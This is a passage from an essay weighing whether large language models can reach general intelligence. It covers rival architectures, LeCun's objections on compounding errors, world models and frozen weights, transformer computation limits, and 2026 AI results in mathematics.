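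Choosing the reward is at least as difficult. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and the system could turn it into a reward based on measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would then use the user's feedback to correct the reward when it led to bad results. This might work for fitness, where problems show up within weeks, but it is much harder to see how it would work for writing a good constitution, where the results take decades to appear and people disagree about what counts as success.

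Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product. If it built AGI without any human data, the claim that AGI must be built from a language model would clearly be false. But DeepMind's record suggests that giving up human data is a disadvantage. Even its theorem prover, AlphaProof, began with pretraining on code and mathematical text.

### Adding explicit rules

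Neurosymbolic systems join a learned model to explicit rules, logic or search. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, a program applies the rules of geometry to deduce everything it can from a diagram. If it gets stuck, a neural network suggests adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the program tries again. Because every deduction follows a fixed rule, a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof. The 2024 version solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems.

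AlphaGeometry's network was a language model in that it predicted tokens, but it learned from about 100 million computer-generated proofs and no human ones. So it wouldn't count as an LLM if the definition requires pretraining on human text.

Other neurosymbolic proposals stay much closer to LLMs. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing giant general models with "societies" of small specialists. They would write down the structure of a field as a knowledge graph, a network of facts linked by named relations, and use it to generate training problems whose answers a program can check. A coordinating model would divide a question about, say, a new drug between a biochemistry specialist and a legal one. They argue that such a society could make a single all-purpose model unnecessary. Because the specialists are themselves small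 language models, the proposal is an argument against the model's size more than against LLMs.

All of these systems depend on someone being able to state the rules. In the 1970s, researchers built a program to diagnose infections by turning doctors' advice into hundreds of if-then rules, so it couldn't include anything the doctors were unable to put into words. Most jobs, unlike geometry, don't have complete rules. Belova and colleagues think that LLMs reason deeply only in mathematics and coding because those fields already have precise abstractions. If they're right, someone would have to build similar abstractions for every other field. This approach has attracted little funding so far. Unreasonable Labs, Yuan Cao's start-up, raised $13.5 million in March, about one-eightieth of AMI's round.

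### Working out how the brain learns

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, forecasts that AGI will come from a learning algorithm similar to the brain's. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a large part, including the cortex, that learns nearly everything during a person's life, and a small, mostly innate part, including the brainstem, that supplies drives such as hunger and curiosity. Engineers would need to reproduce the large part's learning algorithm, but not its trillions of connections. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicted that LLMs would stop short of superintelligence and that brain-like AI would reach it with surprisingly little computing power.

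Researchers have already found one piece of such an algorithm. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects its expectations by the error

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward just received, V is the total reward that the agent expects from a given state onward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and the agent raises its estimate for the state it was in. Neuroscientists later discovered that the brain's dopamine system works in much the same way. Computer scientists had therefore found part of the brain's method without copying it from the brain, which is mild evidence that engineers could find the rest.

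One piece is far from a complete design, though. Nobody has a brain-like algorithm that learns as broadly as a child does, so there is nothing to scale up yet. Such an algorithm might also run badly on current chips, and Hooker noted that companies have little commercial reason to fund neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons more closely. Some of the money described above does fund LeCun's designs, which Transformer classes as loosely brain-inspired.

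Adam Marblestone adds that people may be better only at learning skills that matter in the human world, such as recognizing faces. If he is right, a brain-like AI might be no better than an LLM at predicting how proteins fold. It could still be AGI, since the standard for AGI is what humans can do.

### LLMs as one necessary layer

Some researchers accept much of the criticism of LLMs but still think AGI needs one. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, calls LLMs "necessary but insufficient". He borrows psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. In his view, an LLM is a huge store of System 1 patterns, and AGI also needs a System 2 layer to control that store.

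That layer would have four levels. The lowest selects the patterns that fit the task. The next checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. The third is a memory that records what the system has committed to, and the top level is a governing process that decides when to assert something, revise it or refuse to answer.

Chang describes the lowest level with a score:

S = ρ − d − γ log k

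Here ρ is how strongly the examples in the prompt point to the intended pattern, d is how unstable the model's answers are when someone rewords the input, k is the number of examples, and γ sets the penalty for adding more. The model follows whichever pattern scores highest. In one demonstration, Chang showed models two sums in which a minus sign meant plus, such as 7 − 4 = 11. Every leading LLM he tested then answered 11 to "8 − 3". The models had both patterns available, and a little context determined which one they used. Chang takes this as evidence that many failures come from poor control rather than missing knowledge.

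Chang's argument doesn't establish that the bottom layer has to be an LLM, though he may be right about control. He calls LLMs necessary because, he argues, deliberation needs a rich store of patterns to work on, but a network trained on video could also provide one. In his own example, a four-year-old learns the word "cat" from three or four photos, using patterns acquired over years of looking around and watching television rather than from predicting text.

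AlphaZero uses no text and already combines the two layers that Chang describes, though only for board games. Its network provides fast, automatic judgments, and its tree search provides deliberation by using those judgments to compare possible moves.

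## Objections to LLMs based on how they predict and represent the world

Other designs might reach AGI whether or not an LLM could. LeCun says an LLM couldn't, partly because LLMs write one token at a time, so their mistakes accumulate, and partly because they can't predict the results of their actions. Another objection, from the theory of computation, is that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce a token. These objections apply more strongly to a model that has only learned to predict text than to current systems, which also learn from their own attempts, process images and run programs.

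### Compounding errors

In slides for a seminar at New York University, LeCun declared that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. An autoregressive model is one that writes token by token. LeCun explained the problem in a 2024 interview, which appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance, e, is the same at every step and independent of the other steps, and if the answer can never get back on track, then:

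P(success after n steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per step, the model completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Better models don't help much, because halving e only doubles the number of steps a model can complete at the same success rate.

LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", but his argument relies more on the false premise that a model can't recover from a mistake. A model may write that 17 × 24 is 406, then write that the answer has to end in 8 and change it to 408. In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, the writer Gwern argued that such corrections refute LeCun outright, since the chance that the answer is wrong rises and then falls.

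Suppose the model, or a program that checks its work, fixes 95% of the errors. The rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 61% of the time.

| Errors caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A long enough task still defeats any fixed rate of uncorrected errors, but how long that is depends enormously on the checking.

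Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests an alternative to LeCun's formula in which length almost stops mattering. At each step, an answer that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. Over a long answer, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is about 95%, whether the answer has a thousand steps or a million. LeCun's formula requires every step to be right, but here the answer only has to be right at the end, which is usually what people care about in a proof or a program. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits real models that work with a proof checker, but reports no results.

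More technical versions of LeCun's argument can have the same weakness. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's text is from a reference text, using a distance that can never shrink as the texts get longer. The paper therefore assumes from the start that later tokens can't undo an error.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, also reject the premise that every token is equally likely to be wrong. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context. If a model makes errors only at these tokens, at a rate of 1%, a 1,000-token answer has about 90 tokens that could be wrong and about a 40% chance of containing no errors.

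They also suggest, less convincingly, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, so the decline isn't exponential. But they describe the share of key tokens as stable, and if it is, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text and the decline is still exponential, just slower. They acknowledge that they haven't fitted their formula to data.

Their evidence is better on voting, which means sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. It works because attempts tend to go wrong in different places. It doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, since every attempt then makes the same mistake.

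Another participant in the forum discussion, Razied, blamed imitation rather than autoregression. Suppose a model trained on human text wrongly writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured. Chess books hardly ever contain such errors, so the model may carry on as though the queen were gone. To learn to recover, it would need a vast collection of its own mistakes with corrections, which Razied thought would probably never exist.

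Reinforcement learning has since provided something close to it, because the model learns from its own attempts, including some in which it went wrong and recovered. Razied's point is therefore a serious objection to pure text predictors, but much weaker against a model like GPT-6 Astra.

LeCun's formula still applies when a system uses tools to take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, because the model can't fix them afterward the way it can rewrite a bad paragraph. If each irreversible action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of taking 1,000 of them without one is about 37%. Tools help a model check its work, as the proof checker Lean does in AlphaProof, but they also give it more ways to do permanent harm.

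The same arithmetic applies to people, who cope by taking extra care before irreversible steps. The formula gives the reliability an LLM would need, but it doesn't show that an LLM can't become that reliable. Models can finish increasingly long tasks, which suggests that their rate of uncorrected errors has been falling.

### Predicting the consequences of actions

LeCun's other argument is about planning. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that people can plan because they can predict consequences, according to Kahn. At a summit in India the next month, he said, "Agentic systems cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions, and LLMs cannot do this", as reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. If an AGI must be able to plan, and LLMs can't make the predictions that planning requires, no LLM can be AGI.

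The first premise is hard to dispute. A robot can't safely clear a table if it can't predict that pulling the tablecloth will bring down the vase. The second premise is a factual claim, and researchers have tested versions of it by training small transformers on artificial worlds whose rules they know completely.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's own. The model had to predict the next move from a list of the squares played so far, such as "E3", without ever seeing a board or the rules.

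In games it hadn't seen, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. It can't have done this by memorizing games. When the team removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves (a quarter of all possible games), a model trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

The team tested whether the model kept track of the board by training a probe, a small network that takes another network's internal activity as input. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. Its error rate was 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26% for a probe of an untrained model.

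A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the team also altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc with its color changed. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had had no effect. The alteration worked even for positions that could never arise in a legal game. Othello-GPT was therefore using its internal board to choose moves.

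The model's representation of this board seemed complicated at first, because simple linear probes were wrong over 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well on the same model if they classify squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the test to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and reported accuracies of up to 99% in matching the models' internal features to the board.

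Each move in Othello changes the board, so a model that tracks the board is computing what each move does. This refutes the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a world model. But Othello differs from an everyday setting such as a kitchen in three ways: the board has only 64 squares, the list of moves determines everything on it, and the training data covered the game very thoroughly.

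Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, made a similar case for full-size LLMs in a debate with LeCun. According to The Decoder, he argued that they solve Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data and develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. But people can write down mathematics almost completely, so LeCun could accept both claims and still doubt that LLMs can learn about the physical world.

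### A good map that a model uses badly

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues got a less encouraging result with New York taxis. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north, northwest, east", and the models had to predict the next turn. The models produced a legal turn nearly every time, and usually found the shortest route.

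Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a poor test of whether it has a world model. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no representation of the board, but over 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

So they tested longer sequences. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, and different sets of continuations after routes that end at different intersections. These tests showed that the models' maps were far less coherent than their turns suggested. The street map the team reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models also navigated much worse when the team forced detours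 on them.

Despite this apparent evidence that the models had never learned the map, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the most accurate of them. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the model's internal activity whether the taxi was there. To test the map's streets, they activated the pattern for one intersection, gave the model a turn to make, and looked at which other intersection's pattern grew the most. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of the streets and in the top five for 93%.

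The model also had a "goal compass", a pattern that encoded the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. So the model's ability to follow streets was separate from its ability to head for a destination.

The model's mistakes came mostly from misidentifying the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, mostly in a small part of that space, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the true location is weak, another intersection's pattern can become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true location.

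This happened especially often late in a ride when the destination was still far away. That situation was rare in training, where rides typically started nine moves from the destination. In one test, where the typical distance was 32 moves, the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides, and this rose to 25.6% when the researchers forced detours. Clearing the interference cut the probability that the model gave to illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

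A language model can be fragile even if it has learned the world accurately, a bit like a driver who has a good map but keeps losing track of which corner he is on. A passenger who saw only the wrong turns couldn't tell whether the map or the driver was at fault. Vafa and colleagues were right that the models were fragile, but they looked mainly at the models' outputs, which couldn't show whether the models had learned the world inaccurately.

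LeCun could reasonably reply that an unreliable world model is no good to an agent, whatever the cause. But the cause affects whether the problem can be fixed. A model that can't represent streets needs a new design, while one that loses track of its position might only need training on longer routes or a GPS reading in its input.

### Pulleys, and what text leaves out

Evidence about physical reasoning in full-size LLMs is weaker. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested three versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on pulleys, a classic subject in research on how people imagine machines. The models were given code for drawing a pulley system and had to estimate its mechanical advantage, which is the factor by which the system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The correct answer was always between 1 and 5.

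The models were right between 23% and 26% of the time, only slightly better than the 20% expected from guessing, but their estimates rose with the true value. They seemed to mostly count pulleys, and they largely ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. Counting pulleys often gives roughly the right answer, but it fails when a pulley only changes the direction of the rope.

Robertson and Wolff then paired each working system with a fake one and asked the models which had the greater mechanical advantage. When the parts of the fake were scattered at random, the models did well, with an F1 score of 0.8. (F1 combines two measures of accuracy, and 1 is perfect.) When the fake was properly connected but its ropes transferred no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, about the same as guessing. The models could recognize something that looked like a pulley system but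 couldn't predict whether it would lift the weight. This failure to predict consequences supports LeCun. But the newest of these models dates from November 2024, so we can't infer much from these scores about the best models of 2026.

LeCun attributes such failures to text leaving out most of what babies learn by watching the world. He told Fridman that people don't need to mention what everyone already knows. Fridman objected that people make endless jokes about things like dropped cups, and that a model could infer gravity from enough of these jokes. LeCun answered that most of this early knowledge still isn't in any text. They could both be partly right, since text contains many descriptions of cups falling and breaking but very little about how hard to grip one.

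This explanation counts against models trained only on text, and many current LLMs also learn from images. An LLM that learned from video and robot recordings would get much of the missing information. LeCun separately objects that generating data piece by piece works for language but fails for continuous, noisy data such as video. V-JEPA 2's advantage over a video generator in the robot experiments gives this claim some support. But π0.5, which is built on a vision-language model, did better at pick-and-place than the largest JEPA model in a rough comparison.

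Tools make the second premise even weaker. An LLM that can't picture a pulley system can write a simulation of one, and an agent can try something and look at the result. GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when run in a harness that preserved its reasoning, and mastering them would be very hard without learning what its moves did. Those games are closed and predictable, so this doesn't show that Astra could run a kitchen. But the claim that LLM-based agents can't predict the consequences of their actions at all is no longer plausible.

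### What a transformer can work out in one pass

If someone puts a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups a thousand times, a person finds the ball by following it through each swap. A transformer that has to name the right cup with its next token can't follow the swaps one at a time, because it has a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, and information passes through each once.

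It could do some of the work in parallel. One round of computation could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, leaving 500 rearrangements. The next round would leave 250, and after ten rounds only one would remain. But a longer list of swaps needs more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this intuition in 2023. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve, in one pass, only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed depth and a reasonable number of components can solve these problems however long the input gets. Most specialists believe that the cup problem is outside this class, as is the problem of deciding whether a large network contains a route between two points. Nobody has proved this, so the conclusion that such a transformer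 can't solve these two problems in one pass depends on an assumption.

Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* gives an informal version of this argument. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so Lunt concludes that it can't solve problems that take more than 96 steps per token. This is too pessimistic for the cups, because ten rounds can deal with a thousand swaps. Lunt's own example, the Collatz process, supports the conclusion better. Each step halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, and mathematicians know of no similar shortcut for long runs.

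A transformer can overcome this limit by writing down intermediate steps. If it writes the ball's position after every swap, each new token requires only one easy update. In a follow-up, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this extends what a transformer can compute, by an amount that depends on the number of steps. A handful of steps adds little. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can track any system with a fixed number of possible states, including the cups. If the number can grow as any fixed power of that length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is computer scientists' rough standard for efficiency.

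In the interview with Fridman, LeCun also called reasoning in LLMs "very, very primitive" because they use the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. But he added that the total is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer. A model can therefore use more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens. Developers now train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a hard question can get thousands of times as much computation as an easy one.

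Lunt calls these written steps a "hack" and compares them to thinking for ten seconds, writing down one word and then losing all memory of the problem. The comparison isn't quite right, because a transformer producing a token can use the keys and values from every earlier position, and these contain much more than the words. The taxi model, for instance, computes its location partly from its own earlier location estimates. But Lunt is partly right, because in a standard transformer a result that appears only in the last layer can get back to the first layer only by becoming a token, so the model has to put it into words or compute it again.

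Theorems like these are easy to overinterpret in both directions. A proof that a transformer can do something shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may never find them. Vafa and colleagues mention a proof that transformers with few layers can represent any system with finitely many states. Manhattan's street network is such a system, but their trained models navigated it unreliably.

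Proofs that a transformer can't do something concern inputs of unlimited length. If each round of combining swaps took four layers, a 96-layer model would have 24 rounds, in principle enough for over 16 million swaps. The theorem would still be true, but the limit wouldn't matter in practice. What a model learns also depends on its data and training, but the theory does seem to be a useful guide to the effect of depth. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that making transformers deeper substantially improved their results on the taxi task, while making them wider hardly helped.

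The argument that no LLM could be AGI because of the limit on a single pass also requires LLMs to do something people can't. Nobody can look at 27 and see that the Collatz process takes 111 steps to reach 1. People write out the steps on paper, and a model can do the same in its own text. A model that can run code can write a five-line program that finds the answer in a fraction of a second.

Lunt's deeper worry is about clever jokes, good business ideas and scientific breakthroughs, which Lunt thinks come from a kind of unconscious search that people can't break down into written steps. If so, having an LLM write out more steps might not help, and neither would giving it a tool, since nobody would know what program to write. But no theorem shows that a transformer can't do this kind of thinking, and Lunt acknowledges that the claim is a guess based on using LLMs for programming.

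## Objections to LLMs based on how they learn

Lunt's guess is hard to test because it concerns what happens inside a single act of thought. Other critics start from what outsiders can observe. A released LLM doesn't learn from its work, and it needed far more training text than anyone reads in a lifetime. Skeptics think it only rearranges that text. François Chollet, a former Google engineer who designed the ARC-AGI tests, adds that we can't infer much about intelligence from a high score unless we know how much practice went into it.

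### Frozen weights

A new employee who hears that a client hates phone calls will usually still remember it months later, but an LLM with frozen weights can use that information in later conversations only if the surrounding software includes it in the model's input.

Richard Sutton considers this a flaw in the whole approach. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an LLM in use pursues no goal in the world and gets no signal about whether its answer was right, so it has nothing to learn from. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel a month later that current agents can't do an employee's job, partly because they don't retain what people tell them. He considered this and other gaps solvable, but thought it would take about a decade to work through them. Hassabis, who hasn't given up on LLMs, also lists continuous learning among the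 unsolved problems.

*Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (Sangjun Park, 2026) gives a version of the objection based on neuroscience. Implicit memory, which underlies habits such as braking a car, builds up over many repetitions as the brain corrects its errors. Explicit memory, which depends on a brain region called the hippocampus, can store an event after a single exposure. Each event activates only a few neurons there, so similar events stay separate, and one cue can later bring back a whole scene. Training an LLM is much more like forming a habit, since each example shifts a huge number of weights very slightly. Park argues that long-term planning and reflection on one's own thinking rely on explicit memory, and concludes that more training of this kind won't produce them.

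Evidence from patients with damage to the hippocampus casts doubt on the stronger parts of this argument. Henry Molaison, who could hardly form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on an intelligence test. Park could answer that Molaison had acquired his knowledge before the operation. But Molaison's case suggests that a mind can reason well without forming new memories of events, although it couldn't do a job that requires remembering last week's meeting.

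### Ways around frozen weights

The simplest workaround is to keep everything in the model's input. Suppose an employee hears and reads 20,000 words a day, or roughly 27,000 tokens. A million-token input would then hold about 37 working days of this text, which is enough for many projects but not for a career.

Notes take up less space, but the model has to predict which details will matter later. They also work better for facts than for skills. Much of what an experienced nurse has learned, for example, would be very hard to write down.

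Developers can also update a model's knowledge by retraining it. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ended only about four months before OpenAI released it. But general retraining gives every customer the same weights, so the model won't learn how a particular office works unless that office hands over its records and someone trains a separate copy on them.

Training a copy on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many things, so changing them to add one fact can damage others. Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). In their model of about 1.3 billion parameters, one layer contains a table of about a million memory slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the network looks up the few slots whose keys match best and combines their values, so any text uses only a tiny part of the table.

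When a new fact arrives, the software runs it through the model and counts which slots it uses. Some of these slots also serve nearly every other text, and overwriting them would do a lot of harm. The software therefore gives each slot i a score:

score(i) = (share of the new text's lookups that go to slot i) × log[(B + 1)/(bᵢ + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary training text, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. With B = 1,000, a slot that every batch uses scores zero, however heavily the new fact relies on it. If only nine batches use the slot, the software multiplies its share by about 4.6. Gradient descent then changes only the values in the highest-scoring slots.

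Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts this way, and its F1 score on unrelated questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. The first method works for roughly the reason Park gives for the hippocampus, which is that memories interfere less with each other when they use few and different parts.

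An 11% loss is still a lot for a system that has to keep learning for years. If every thousand facts lowered the remaining score by 11%, the model would keep only about 31% of its original score after ten thousand. Trivia is also much easier to teach than a profession, and results from a model this small may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

Another approach has the model write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model rewrite a passage as study notes, then trained it on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that improved the model's answers. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without the passage in view, rose from about 33% to 47%. But the model increasingly forgot earlier passages as it was trained on later ones.

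Companies also freeze the weights partly by choice. They test a checkpoint before selling it, and those tests would be much less useful if the model then changed differently for each customer. So even a good method for updating weights might take a while to reach products.

### How much data a child gets

LeCun often compares an LLM's training text with what a small child sees. In the usual version, an LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

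16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The arithmetic is right, and 16,000 hours comes to a plausible 11 hours a day. The estimate of how much data the optic nerves carry is less certain. In his 2024 interview with Fridman, LeCun used 20 million bytes a second and got a total of 10¹⁵ bytes.

The bigger problem is that bytes may not measure anything relevant to learning. By this count, an hour spent looking at a bedroom ceiling supplies 7.2 billion bytes, as much as several thousand books. Most of those bytes repeat what came a moment before, whereas books contain much less repetition. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behavior, such as typing or playing a game, expresses only about 10 bits of information a second. At that rate, the child's four years would come to about 72 million bytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure,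 though that isn't the right figure for learning either.

Children who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent without any of this visual data, so the number of visual bytes can't be what makes the difference. But these children do learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement, and LeCun can still argue that text leaves out a great deal about it.

The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the more common complaint that people learn from far less data than LLMs. If bytes are the right measure, the child and the LLM get about the same amount of data, but the LLM gets the wrong kind, which developers could try to fix with video. If words are the right measure, people need thousands of times less data, and more video wouldn't fix that. A critic has to choose between these arguments, or at least say which one they mean.

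LeCun made the efficiency argument again on November 22, 2026, in a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while cars still can't drive themselves everywhere despite billions of hours of training data. Someone replied that "the 17 year old had 17 years of training". That is a fair point, because the teenager already knows what a pedestrian is and how things move before the first lesson. By the same standard, we should compare an LLM's pretraining to those 17 years and ask how much more training it needs afterward.

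LLMs sometimes need very few examples to learn a task. In Chang's demonstration, two sums taught every leading model he tested that a minus sign meant plus. But two examples wouldn't teach a robot to fold shirts, and the reply about the teenager doesn't explain why driving systems need so much data of their own. The gap between people and AI in how much data they need seems smallest where a new task resembles something in the training text, and largest in physical work.

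### Whether LLMs can find anything new

Mathematics is a good test of the claim that LLMs only recombine what they have seen, because a program can check a proof and experts can search the literature for earlier versions. An early case supported the skeptics. In October 2025, OpenAI's then vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, objected that GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published.

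Bloom later helped build a test that excludes this possibility. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each one in the formal language of the Lean proof checker. It gets one try per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet connection, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Since nobody knew a proof of any of these conjectures in August, a model trained before then can't have memorized one.

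Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems, of which GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%). Hardly any mathematician could settle even one of these problems in three days. Two successes are enough to refute the claim that an LLM can never get beyond its training data, though they don't show that it does so reliably.

The fixed-budget result also became a poor guide to what AI could do with more resources. By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch keeps such solutions separate from the benchmark scores because they didn't follow its rules.

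Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a function that encodes the prime numbers equals zero. Mowshowitz had mentioned this proof but not yet examined it. It is 17 million lines of Lean code.

The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. An error is therefore very unlikely.

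Alpöge chose the approach and steered toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps in areas where he was not an expert. We don't know whether Claude would have found the proof without his direction.

Choosing where to look may generally be an important part of the work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes a report that two other models, Sol and Fable, reproduced one of Astra's results in ordinary chats once people asked them to. But knowing that a problem has a solution makes it considerably easier to solve.

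Whether the Riemann proof counts as new depends on what the critic means by recombination. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March 2026 that such a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it apparently needed no new kind of mathematics. He sorted the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs.

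Zador isn't a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically, using file names and the names of results. The proof's breadth may also partly reflect its length, since Alpöge's library had to include background results that a normal paper would just cite. But if the map is roughly right, the proof recombines existing ideas on a scale no person had managed. Mathematicians have long counted unexpected connections among their best discoveries, so it would be odd not to count those an LLM finds. Skeptics can still say that no LLM has invented a new field or a concept that changes what people work on.

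They can also doubt that this ability extends beyond mathematics. Lean rejects every invalid argument, so a model can propose thousands of bad ideas without misleading anyone. No program can check a marketing plan that way. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, much as Belova and colleagues would expect.

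Several of the year's other results are less certain. None of the ten that OpenAI announced for Astra in August had been peer reviewed when SiliconANGLE reported them. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, checked that the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release were internally consistent, but this doesn't establish that each one proves the result named in its title. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but it relied on a numerical certificate that they had not released by late November. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof.

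### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet would not be satisfied by a list of solved problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a bad measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some technical terms, his formula is:

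intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is the practice it got, and the difficulty of generalizing depends on how far the task is from that practice. If two people play chess equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, the first has shown more intelligence in this sense.

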